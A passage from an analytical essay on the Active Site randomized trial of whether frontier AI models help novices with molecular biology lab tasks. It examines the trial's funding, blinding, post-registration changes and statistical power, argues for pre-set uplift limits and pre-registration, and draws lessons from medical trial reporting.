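The other planned measures showed a similar pattern. On average, the AI arm finished cell culture about six days sooner (P = 0.02), counting people who never succeeded as having taken the whole period. The organisers had also registered a halfway milestone for each task. More of the AI arm reached it in cell culture (75% against 65%), cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA measurement (18% against 9%). In virus production, ten people in each arm reached it. None of these milestone differences was statistically significant. Together, the planned results suggest that AI helped somewhat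 with cell culture and that its effect on the other tasks is unclear.

### The analyses added later

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fit statistical models that combined all five tasks. They had not planned this analysis and label it post-hoc. In the model they chose, each task has its own difficulty, each participant has their own skill level, and the effect of AI can vary from task to task. But the model assumes that these effects are related, so results from the other tasks help estimate the effect on a task with few successes.

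For a "typical" task of this kind, the model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the model is right) of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the primary outcome has the same upper limit by coincidence. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps.

For the core tasks, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The planned comparison gave 0.79. The estimate moved from slight harm to modest benefit because the model used data from tasks where the AI arm did better. That is a sensible way to use limited data, and three alternative versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates. However, five tasks give limited information about how the effect varies between tasks, and the researchers chose the method after seeing that the planned one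 was uninformative.

Readers have already confused the two kinds of result. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's own summary, gives the success rates of 5% and 7%, then puts uplift for the average novice between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range comes from the post-hoc model. The planned interval for those two rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the summary makes the trial look more precise than it was. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, describes the 1.4-fold estimate as an improvement in step-by-step advancement, but that figure estimates success at whole tasks.

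Hong and colleagues studied step-by-step progress in a separate exploratory analysis. They divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's summary gives the figure as 16 out of 17.) In another model, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

Twenty-one out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a small early lead can show up again at every later step. The choice of steps matters too. For virus production, the intermediate step required a much lower standard than the registered milestone, on which the arms had tied.

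The chat logs may partly explain why the models didn't help more. Participants in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, and heavier users did no better at cell culture. Both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the AI arm lost confidence that the models were helping, while the control arm became more convinced that they would have helped. Righetti points out that a trial like this measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, so it may understate what more practised users could do with the same model.

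### Who paid and who could stop publication

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The Forum is an industry body, and its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as founding members. The three companies whose models were tested in the trial therefore all belonged to an organisation that funded it.

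Hong and colleagues write that the funders advised on parts of the design but "did not hold authority over design or implementation". That leaves out publication. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, assessed whether publishing would be ethically risky, and authorised publication. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on it. The paper names ten members:

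- Alex Anwyl-Irvine
- Juan Cambeiro
- Sarah Carter
- Samuel Curtis
- Daniel Gastfriend
- Jens Kuhn
- Chris Meserole
- Michael Patteson
- Claire Qureshi
- Kathleen Vogel

It doesn't identify which two represented the funders, how the board voted, or whether one member could block publication.

Such a board makes sense because a detailed account of how novices learn to make viruses could be an information hazard, and somebody other than the researchers should consider that before it appears. But the same power would let a funder delay an embarrassing result and cite safety as the reason. Nothing suggests that this happened. The paper came out six months after the trial ended, which is quick for a study of this size. The industry had no reason to suppress this result, though, so we don't know how the arrangement would have worked if the AI arm had done three times as well as the controls.

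Fifteen staff from six developers also helped with design and operations, according to the acknowledgements: four from Anthropic, three each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and one each from Meta and Amazon. Some contact was unavoidable because only the developers could switch off their classifiers. Their advice on design is a greater concern, because a harder task or a stricter pass mark makes a null result more likely, even if there are good scientific reasons for the change. The paper doesn't record who suggested what.

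The authors declare no competing interests. This may be right in a narrow sense, since none of them lists a developer as an employer. But Active Site hopes to repeat the trial, and its summary invites funders to get in touch. Developers are among the most likely funders and have to provide access to their models, so Active Site has an interest in staying on good terms with them. The paper discloses the funding, the board seats and the developers' help, but in different places, and the declaration mentions none of them.

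### Keeping the staff in the dark

The protections against bias inside the trial were much stronger. An independent statistician, whom the paper doesn't name, assigned participants to the arms using the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Randomness Beacon, which publishes new random numbers at regular intervals. The organisers had registered in advance the times whose numbers they would use. Nobody could know those numbers beforehand, so nobody could steer the most promising students into a particular arm. Anyone can rerun the published program to check that it works as described.

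The statistician loaded the assignments directly into a database that hid them from the staff. Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples but took no part in designing the trial, scoring it or analysing the data. Participants submitted samples under code names, and the coordinators mixed samples from both arms before passing them on. The scientists who scored the samples did not know whose work they were looking at.

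This blinding was probably imperfect, because the two arms worked in separate rooms and the safety officers watching them almost certainly knew which room had the chatbots. But most of the scores came from instruments that counted cells or measured quantities, so a scorer's hopes could have had little influence on the result.

The trial also had an adjudication committee of three: Jasper Götting, Lennart Justen and Moritz Hanke. Without knowing who was in which arm, they decided which participants had attended enough to count in the analysis of full attenders. These decisions mattered because cell culture success reached statistical significance only in that analysis. The committee did not rule on disputed results.

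Götting also appears in the acknowledgements among the SecureBio staff who helped with the trial. SecureBio developed a virology benchmark that the organisers used in choosing the models, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* lists that benchmark among the work the Forum has supported. Jon Sanders and Nelly Mak of SecureBio, who co-wrote the later reanalysis, had helped with the original trial or commented on the paper. The people checking this trial had often helped with it. None of this is improper, and it's hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists.

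### What changed after registration

The organisers registered a plan before participants began work. They then made several changes, all before unblinding, when the analysts learn which arm each participant was in.

| Change | When | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looser pipetting standard for moving on to other tasks; from day 10, no standard | Day 2 | Few people were passing |
| Amount of product required in cloning cut to a fifth | Before anyone submitted a sample | The supplied kit couldn't reliably produce more |
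| Detailed statistical analysis plan registered | After the trial began | None stated |
| Fisher's exact test replaces the z-test | In the analysis plan | Too few successes for the z-test |
| Amount of virus required cut to a fifth | After the trial ended | Participants had received limited materials |

The change to the cloning standard is the easiest to accept, because it was made before there were any results to influence it. The pipetting change came early and applied to everyone. If it had any effect, it probably helped the control arm slightly, because controls were slower to pass and the original rule would have held more of them back. People who struggled with a pipette were unlikely to complete all three core tasks anyway.

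The change to the virus production threshold deserves the most suspicion. It affected one of the three core tasks and came after the trial had ended, when the team could have known how much virus participants had produced. The team could not have known which arm would benefit, but choosing a threshold after seeing the measurements can still change the number of successes. The paper doesn't report the results under the original threshold.

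The lower threshold can't have hidden a significant effect on the primary outcome, at least under the test that the researchers used. A stricter threshold could only have removed successes from the four in the AI arm and the five in the control arm. If it had removed all five from the control arm and none from the AI arm, Fisher's exact test would give a P value of 0.06, which is not significant. The lower threshold could have changed the separate result for virus production, where 14 people in the AI arm and nine in the control arm succeeded.

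Switching from a z-test to Fisher's exact test was clearly right, because the primary outcome had nine successes. A z-test relies on an approximation that works badly when successes are rare, while Fisher's test calculates the probability exactly. The switch did not change the conclusion on the primary outcome, because the AI arm did worse and a one-sided test for a benefit could not have been significant with either method.

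But 95 people succeeded at cell culture, which is more than enough for a z-test. The simplest version, run on the published counts (53 of 77 against 42 of 76), gives a P value of about 0.04. Fisher's test gives 0.059, and a z-test with the usual correction for small samples gives about 0.06. So the choice of test may have decided whether the paper could report one statistically significant benefit from AI or none. The team made that choice while blinded, and Fisher's test is a respectable, cautious option. The evidence is the same whichever test is used, and a reader who looks at the 13.6-point gap and its interval will not be misled by either result.

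The team could make these choices because it settled the analysis plan late. Its reason for changing the test implies that it already knew successes were scarce by then, although not how they were divided between the arms. Registering the full plan before the first session would have removed any doubt about whether the results influenced the choices. Even so, reversing any single change on the list could not have made the primary result a significant finding of uplift. Restoring both the old virus threshold and the old z-test could have, but only if that threshold had disqualified all five successful controls and at most one of the four people who succeeded in the AI arm.

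### What the notebooks showed

The paper left open why the models had not helped more. Hong and colleagues had noticed that the models often gave wrong advice about cloning, and that participants in the AI arm asked for materials sooner than those in the control arm but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND quantified these observations.

Rodriguez and colleagues recoded the planning step of the cloning task from the notebooks. The table shows their counts, based on what people used, next to the original counts, based on what people requested.

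| Stage of the cloning task | Original coding | Recoding from notebooks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the AI arm | 77 | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also had a workable method | not coded | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 31 began their last attempt with a plan that could not have worked. The recoding also weakens the step-by-step analysis, which included requesting the right materials as one of its 22 steps. The AI arm's lead on that step may be partly due to people who ordered wrong materials along with the right ones.

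If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and they had then succeeded at the same 41% rate as the 29, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI arm, compared with the 18% of the control arm who actually completed it. This estimate is optimistic, because the others would probably have succeeded at a lower rate, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, bad advice alone could have hidden a substantial effect.

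The reanalysis has weaknesses that the trial was designed to avoid. Anyone reading a participant's conversations with a chatbot knows which arm that participant was in. Rodriguez and colleagues also chose the planning step after the results were public, partly because they expected models to be good at it. The finding supports SecureBio's earlier public argument that people exaggerate the tacit-knowledge barrier. But what someone used in an experiment is a fairly objective fact, and other researchers with access to the notebooks could check the recoding.

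Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models avoid several of the 2025 models' mistakes and cope much better with badly written prompts. Coping with bad prompts may matter as much as giving better advice, because novices often don't know what to ask. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. They are probably right about cloning, but no public trial has yet tested the 2026 models with a new group of novices in the lab.

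## Choosing the people, the tasks and the pass rule

Anyone who repeats the Active Site trial with 2026 models must first decide who takes part, how hard the tasks are and what result counts as reassuring. Each of these choices can hide uplift, and each is usually defensible, so outsiders find it hard to object afterwards.

### Design choices that hide uplift

A trial can easily miss uplift if its participants are complete beginners, who may fail with or without AI, or trained biologists, who may succeed with or without it. The report on the Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), predicts that most studies will use college students, who tend to be motivated and familiar with AI. But a sponsor could just as easily recruit people who have hardly used a chatbot.

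The 33 recommendations in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) include defining the study population by both subject expertise and skill with AI, and measuring both before random assignment so that researchers can balance the arms. Active Site balanced its arms only by whether people preferred the morning or afternoon session, to make sure there were enough workstations.

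Poor training in using AI can make a strong model look weak. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of general instruction with no examples from the tasks. Participants' use of the models over the eight weeks then ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (fragments of words). Someone planning a weapon could practise for months. A better approach is to train people for as long as they need to pass a test, such as getting a model to diagnose a problem from a photograph.

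*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that incentives may have a dramatic effect on performance. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people doing their written tasks by the hour, with no reward for good answers, and argue that this gave them little reason to cheat. A large prize for success would better imitate a determined attacker's motivation, but it would also tempt people in the control arm to use AI in secret, so they would need close monitoring.

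Tasks can be too easy as well as too hard. If 80% of the control arm succeeds, AI can raise the success rate by at most 20 percentage points. Organisers can avoid both problems by piloting each task on people without AI and keeping the tasks of medium difficulty. An outsider could draw the tasks from a shared library, to stop a sponsor from choosing ones on which its model happens to be weak. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists standardised task libraries among the solutions that emerged from interviews with 16 practitioners. The library would have to stay partly secret, or developers could train their models on it.

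A time limit can make AI's effect look larger or smaller than it is. If AI mainly makes people faster, a short trial exaggerates its effect on who eventually succeeds. If participants in both arms need longer than the trial allows, the trial misses the effect. Active Site released its RNA task only at session 23, for logistical reasons, so participants had 17 of the 39 sessions to attempt it. Reporting the success rate at several points in time, as Active Site did, lets readers see whether the deadline mattered.

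The control arm may give a sponsor the most freedom to influence the result, because AI tends to look more useful the fewer resources the controls have. Active Site's controls could not email an expert or post a question on a forum, which a real novice could do. One solution is to give both arms everything a real person would have, with AI access as the only difference. But forum users may reply with text from a chatbot, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that control participants can use commercial AI after hours.

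It also warns that one participant can contaminate a shared laboratory hood and ruin other people's samples. The arms of Active Site's trial worked in separate rooms, so such contamination could have lowered one arm's results without affecting the other's.

### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants matters as much as any of these choices. For a comparison of two success rates, the usual approximation for the number needed in each arm is:

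n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates expected without and with AI. The value of z₁ depends on how strict the test is, and is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5%. The value of z₂ depends on power (the probability of detecting a real effect), and is 1.282 for 90% power. With these values, the first term is 8.56.

Active Site assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. With those rates, the formula gives 8.56 × (0.153 + 0.241) / 0.216², or 72 people per arm. A slightly more exact version gives 75, the number the organisers used.

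Only 6.6% of controls succeeded. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial needs roughly 350 participants per arm (8.56 × (0.062 + 0.115) / 0.066²), more than four times as many as Active Site had. Detecting a doubling takes about 90 per arm if the control rate is 20%, and about 2,500 if it is 1%.

Based on pilot simulations, the organisers expected 58.5% of controls to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. They expected 53% to succeed at cell culture and 55% did, which is odd because the paper says that controls did much better at cell culture than anticipated. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted overall success rates of 12% and 27%. With those rates, the trial would have needed about 120 people per arm, which is larger than the actual trial but still not nearly large enough.

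A control rate based on five successes is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 14%. Across that range, the number of participants needed per arm to detect a doubling falls from nearly 900 to about 140. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots for future trials. Organisers can also plan in advance to check the overall success rate partway through, without seeing which arm the successes came from, and to recruit more people if it is low.

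### The trouble with "no significant uplift"

Suppose a developer may relax its safeguards if a trial finds no significant uplift. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the success rate in their control group, their trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2. A model that doubled a novice's odds of success would therefore have passed about 64% of the time. At an odds ratio of 3, the power was 73%, so a model that tripled the odds would have passed 27% of the time.

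Statisticians often distrust power calculations made after a trial, because many use the effect the trial found. This one took only the control rate from the data and estimated the power to detect effects of a stated size, so the objection doesn't apply.

The rule rewards small trials, and a stricter standard of evidence would make this worse. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend a threshold of P < 0.005 for new claims about what AI does, because early false positives can set bad precedents. That threshold is sensible for a claim that AI raises productivity, but if it decided whether a model was dangerous, a trial of Active Site's size would miss a doubling of the odds about 91% of the time. The guidelines also advise treating P values as a continuous measure of evidence instead of a pass mark.

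### When bluffing pays

Economists have studied similar tests as a game between a regulator and a company that knows more about its product. In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) considers a drug company deciding whether to pay for a trial. The company can expect to profit if its chance of approval exceeds the trial's cost divided by the value of approval. The regulator can therefore deter companies from testing useless drugs by keeping those drugs' chance of approval below that ratio, which Tetenov estimates at around 15% for an average late-stage trial. In an earlier version, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), he argues that the supply of bad ideas is almost unlimited, so a regulator that makes them profitable can expect to receive many.

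*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million and approves 5% of useless drugs. If approval is worth $100 million, the maker of a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless. Cutting the false-approval rate to 0.5% would make testing a useless drug unprofitable again.

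Drug regulators limit the chance that a useless drug passes. In an uplift trial, the equivalent error is passing a dangerous model. A rule of "no significant uplift" does not limit the chance of this error, because the test's 5% significance level limits only the chance of a false alarm about a harmless model.

Suppose a developer privately expects its model to double novices' odds, the trial costs $1.9 million, and passing is worth $10 million (an illustrative figure) because the company can then run lighter safeguards. With a 64% chance of passing, the developer's expected gain is 0.64 × $10 million − $1.9 million = $4.5 million. The table compares this with two stricter rules at the same trial cost.

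| Chance that the dangerous model passes | Expected gain if passing is worth $10m | Value of passing above which a bluff pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64% | $4.5m | $3m |
| 5% | −$1.4m | $38m |
| 0.5% | −$1.85m | $380m |

Even a 5% chance may be too generous, because avoiding a week's delay could be worth more than $38 million to a company of OpenAI's size. The standard therefore has to depend on how much the developer stands to gain.

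A good rule also deters companies that expect to fail, and *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) shows how a regulator can then learn from a company's decision to run a trial. Under the 64% rule, developers of safe and dangerous models would both volunteer, so the regulator would learn nothing from that decision.

The theory has limits. It applies only to optional trials. If the law requires a trial, deterrence is irrelevant and the false-pass rate matters directly. Developers may also be unsure how dangerous their models are, although Tetenov finds that his rule still works under some forms of uncertainty. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) points out that a strict threshold discourages fishing for a favourable result only to the extent that collecting data is costly. Reanalysing old data costs almost nothing, which is one reason to deposit the pass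 rule in advance.

The example also assumes that a failed trial costs the developer only the price of running it. If the developer had to publish the failure and lost $50 million as a result, bluffing would lose it $13.5 million on average, even under the 64% rule. A developer with a harmless model and a 95% chance of passing would still gain about $5 million on average.

### Setting the limit beforehand

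A better rule requires the developer to show that uplift is small. Before the trial, someone sets the largest tolerable uplift, and the model passes only if the upper bound of the estimate is below that limit. Drug researchers use the same logic in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an old one.

With a one-sided 95% bound, a model whose true uplift is exactly at the limit passes about 5% of the time, however many people take part. Models with greater uplift pass less often. The table compares the two rules when 6.6% of controls succeed and the limit is 6.6 percentage points, which would double the success rate. The figures are approximate, especially for the smaller trials.

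| People per arm | Doubling passes under "no significant uplift" | Doubling passes under the limit | Model with no effect passes under the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 71% | 5% | 38% |
| 75 | 62% | 5% | 49% |
| 150 | 39% | 5% | 74% |
| 350 | 10% | 5% | 97% |

Under the limit, a small trial hurts the developer of a harmless model, so that developer has a reason to pay for a large one.

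The number of participants needed depends heavily on the limit on uplift. If AI adds nothing, a 90% chance of passing requires 8.56 × 2p(1 − p) / L² participants per arm, where p is the control group's success rate and L is the limit. A model that adds a tolerable two percentage points needs a larger trial for the same chance of passing, because its effect is closer to the limit.

| Limit (percentage points) | People per arm if AI adds nothing | People per arm if AI adds 2 points |
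| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 50 | 70 |
| 10 | 110 | 190 |
| 5 | 420 | 1,330 |
| 2 | 2,640 | no size is enough |

Active Site's result would have met a 10-point limit but not a 5-point one. At Active Site's average cost per participant, a trial with 420 people per arm would cost about $10 million. METR reports that most costs are fixed, so the actual cost would probably be lower.

Statistics cannot determine where the limit should be. Because the public bears the risk, a public body should set the limit, or at least approve it.

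The limit doesn't solve the other design problems, and it makes some of them more important. Carelessness blurs the difference between the two arms, which usually hurts the sponsor of an ordinary drug trial but helps a sponsor trying to show that there is no difference. If a tenth of the controls secretly use AI and a tenth of the AI arm ignores it, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to about 8.

The organisers can guard against this by including a task on which AI is already known to help. If the trial doesn't detect uplift on that task, finding none on the others shouldn't count as a pass. The organisers can also estimate the effect among people who used the AI as instructed, and require the model to pass on that estimate too. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend this estimate as a secondary check.

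### Whether any model could pass

Developers can reasonably object that hardly any model would pass. Drug trials have a similar problem. Senn (2025), in *Relevant significance?*, explains that a standard drug trial is sized so that the hoped-for effect is 2.8 times the standard error, which gives it an 80% chance of ordinary statistical significance. If a regulator also requires the result to clear a limit of clinical relevance, a trial of that size can easily fail a treatment that works as hoped. An uplift trial needs a gap of 2.9 standard errors between the true uplift and the limit to have a 90% chance of passing, which requires many participants when the limit is tight.

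Recording how far each participant gets, instead of only whether they finish, would help most. With a yes-or-no result, someone who failed at the last step counts the same as someone who never started. If a model has no effect, a trial with a 6.6% success rate needs about 580 people per arm to rule out an odds ratio of 2. About 110 per arm would be enough if participants were spread evenly over five levels of progress. The smaller figure also assumes that AI shifts the odds equally at every level. A model that helped only with the last and hardest step could pass this test and still be dangerous, so the organisers should also set a looser limit on final success.

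Measuring more outcomes can give a model more chances to pass. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus argue in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that the less each extra hypothesis adds to research costs, the more researchers should correct for multiple tests. This applies fairly well to uplift trials, because measuring another step costs little once the participants are in the laboratory. If a model could pass on any one of several outcomes, the test on each would have to be stricter. Extra outcomes would give a dangerous model no advantage if it had to pass on all of them.

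Easier tasks reduce the number of participants needed only if the pass rule limits the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's. If the model has no effect, ruling out a doubling of the success rate takes about 240 people per group when 6.6% of controls succeed, and about 70 when 20% do. But a fixed limit of five percentage points becomes harder to meet as tasks get easier, because success rates vary more from sample to sample as they approach 50%. An easier task may also leave out the step where AI helps most.

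A third option is to combine trials. Five or six trials of Active Site's size would together meet a five-point limit if AI had no effect. At METR's suggested pace of two a year, they would take almost three years, and the result would be an average over several generations of models. That average could reassure people about the older models but would provide little evidence about the newest, which is usually the one in question.

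Combining trials also lets a developer keep going until it gets a good result. If each trial has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, a developer that runs five and submits the best has a 23% chance of getting such a model passed. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, address this with a running score of evidence called an e-process. In an uplift trial, the score would rise as evidence of safety accumulated. For a model at or above the limit, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 would be at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checked the results and whenever it stopped.

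This would also allow staged rewards. Chugg and colleagues show that a bad entrant cannot profit on average if the payments, each divided by the score needed to earn it, add up to no more than the cost of entry. If a trial costs $1.9 million, a regulator could allow a limited release worth $19 million at a score of 20 and a wider one worth another $95 million at a score of 100. Dividing each release's value by its score gives $0.95 million, so the two together equal the cost of the trial.

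Failing the trial doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the trial may have been too small. The usual consequence would be that existing safeguards stay on, which is tolerable for a company that already runs them. The result is much harder on a developer that wants to publish a model's weights, but that developer is asking for a permission that nobody can withdraw later.

### Novices or experts

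Some critics think that even a well-designed novice trial studies the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before beginners do. By the time novices succeed, people with some training may have been using AI for years to get past the steps where they were stuck. Past attackers were often not novices. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

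The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means. A country of 300 million would then have 300 such people, with an expected 0.2 among its 200,000 biology PhDs. If AI raised the novices' success rate by one percentage point, it would add three expected successes, compared with 0.1 if it raised the experts' rate by 50 points.

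This crude calculation assumes that expertise is unrelated to intent and that an expert's success would do no more damage than a novice's. It also leaves out people with intermediate expertise. At the rate that Jia and colleagues cite, American universities award about 1.3 million biology degrees in a decade, more than six times the number of PhDs in the example. Biology graduates are probably the best group for the next trial, because they start much closer to success than novices do, there are enough of them to recruit, and both sides of the argument have reason to worry about them.

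In the METR essay, Righetti considers the novice trial informative about many other threats, partly because models' benchmark scores are correlated across subjects. The correlation is some evidence that a model good at one kind of biology is good at another, but it doesn't show that experts and novices gain equally from using such a model.

Testing experts is difficult partly because they vary widely in skill. A postdoctoral researcher with three years of lab experience and a professor with twenty are both experts, and a small trial could easily put more of the stronger ones in one arm. Random assignment solves this if there are enough experts, perhaps a hundred. A crossover design needs fewer, because each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order.

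Suppose AI improves a quality score by half a standard deviation, and an expert's scores on two tasks have a correlation of 0.6. A trial with separate arms needs about 138 experts for 90% power, while a crossover, in which each expert does one task with AI and one without, needs about 28. But experts in a crossover may apply what they learned from AI to the task they do without it, and two research problems are rarely equally hard.

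Novel work is even harder to assess, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Evaluators could use harmless problems with unpublished solutions, or ask specialists to grade the work without telling them who had access to AI. The *Principles and Guidelines* suggest a minimum level of agreement between such graders, such as a coefficient above 0.70. METR adds that research with dangerous applications needs more careful oversight, but it thinks these problems can be solved and wants pilots to begin now.

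Waiting may make expert trials harder to run. METR (2026), a February update on a study of AI and software developers' productivity, reported that 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed were keeping some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study was therefore probably missing the tasks on which AI helped most and underestimating AI's effect on productivity. If biologists come to depend on AI in the same way, those who gain most from it may be the least willing to join a trial that could assign them to the control arm.

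## Registering the plan and guaranteeing publication

A strict pass rule offers no protection if the people running the trial can change it after seeing the results or withhold an unwelcome result. Pre-registration (depositing a time-stamped plan before any data exist) lets readers detect such changes. Organisers have to guarantee publication separately, and the record of medical trials suggests that this is harder.

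### What the plan has to contain

The table shows the entries for an invented trial of novices, and what a sponsor could do if each entry were missing or vague.

| Entry | Example | What a vague entry would allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis | AI access adds less than five percentage points to the share of novices who complete all three tasks | Claiming later that the trial tested something else |
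| Population | 840 adults with under two weeks of laboratory experience who have passed a test of skill with AI | Recruiting people who barely use chatbots |
| Model versions | The exact build, its tools and which filters are off | Testing a weaker version than the one on sale |
| Outcomes | All three tasks within eight weeks, with a pass mark for each | Headlining whichever outcome shows no gap |
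| Analysis | The statistical method, the treatment of dropouts and the code | Trying several analyses and reporting one |
| Pass rule | The upper 95% bound on uplift is below five points | Calling any non-significant result reassuring |
| Amendments | Only before unblinding, with a date and a reason | Quietly moving a pass mark |
| Publication date | 90 days after the last session | Waiting until a newer model makes the result stale |
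| Consequences | What the developer will do after each possible result | Explaining the result away |

A trial with a five-percentage-point limit needs about 840 participants if 6.6% of the control arm succeeds, as in the Active Site trial, and the AI has no effect.

The safest way to register an analysis is to deposit the computer code, tested on made-up data. A sentence such as "we will compare success rates between the arms" doesn't specify which test to use or how to count people who drop out. Hong and colleagues wrote their analysis code before unblinding and have since published it. The code should be deposited with the rest of the registration before the first session.

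Long trials produce surprises, so a plan that forbade all changes would be unworkable. The CONSORT guidelines, which many medical journals endorse, let researchers change their outcome measures if they disclose and explain the change. An uplift trial should also report the result under the original plan and state whether anyone had seen outcome data when the team made the change.

Medical registries have no equivalent of the table's last entry, because a regulator decides what happens to the drug. With a frontier model, the developer usually decides, so it should commit in advance to how it will respond to each result. If the whole confidence interval for uplift lies below five points, the developer might relax its filters for biologists. If the whole interval lies above five points, it might treat the model as past the next threshold and inform the government. If the interval includes five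 points, the developer keeps the existing safeguards and can't cite the trial as reassurance.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an example of such a commitment. Its imaginary developer tells the British and American government AI institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model gives novices an uplift of at least 30 percentage points, which would not be enough by itself. A critic who reads the rule before the trial can object to it while nobody knows which side the objection will help.

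### What happened in medicine

Some of the clearest evidence of selective reporting comes from antidepressant trials. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) searched the journals for each of 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covering 12 drugs.

| FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as negative or questionable | Not published |
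| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The FDA reviewed 74 antidepressant trials and judged 51% of them positive. Journals published 51 of the trials, and 94% of those appeared positive. The published results made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full set of results did. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had rejected them.

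The FDA had the results of all 74 trials, because companies must report them to win approval, but doctors were still misled. An AI developer that gives its plan and results only to a government institute could leave the public misled in the same way.

Public registration may have a large effect. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none was on the public registry before publication, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and two (8%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Twelve of the 25 found a benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which the researchers might have presented as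 the main result if they had not already declared a main outcome.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain part of the drop. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials more often compared new drugs with effective treatments, which is a harder test, but about 60% used placebos in both periods. They also discuss the argument that fewer effective drugs were in development. In their table, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened, so many researchers probably registered trials that were already under way. Registration probably explains some of the fall from 57% to 8%, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

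In AI trials, the bias would usually run the other way, towards finding no effect. A developer free to choose the main outcome after seeing the Active Site trial's results would have picked molecular cloning, where the AI arm did slightly worse, over cell culture, where it did better. If developers would otherwise choose like this, compulsory registration should increase the share of trials that report uplift.

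Reporting of antidepressant trials has improved since the original study. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update also called *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. Researchers had reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11% in the original study, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect had halved. But five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone, were never published, and the update lists no public registry number for any of them.

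Someone also needs to compare the registered plan with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They counted openly declared changes as correct, a standard that Active Site's amendments would have met, but 58 of the trials still needed a correction. The trials included an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each, and only 76% of the planned main outcomes were reported correctly. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received.

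Each comparison took between one and seven hours. That is a lot of work for a journal that handles hundreds of trials, but one person could check every public uplift trial so far in about a week.

Many trials also report their results late or never. US law requires many trials to post results on the public registry within a year of completion. *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* cites DeVito and colleagues, who found that only 1,722 of 4,209 trials due by September 2019 (41%) had met the deadline. In March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that nearly 30% of the trials the FDA considered very likely to fall under the rule had no public results.

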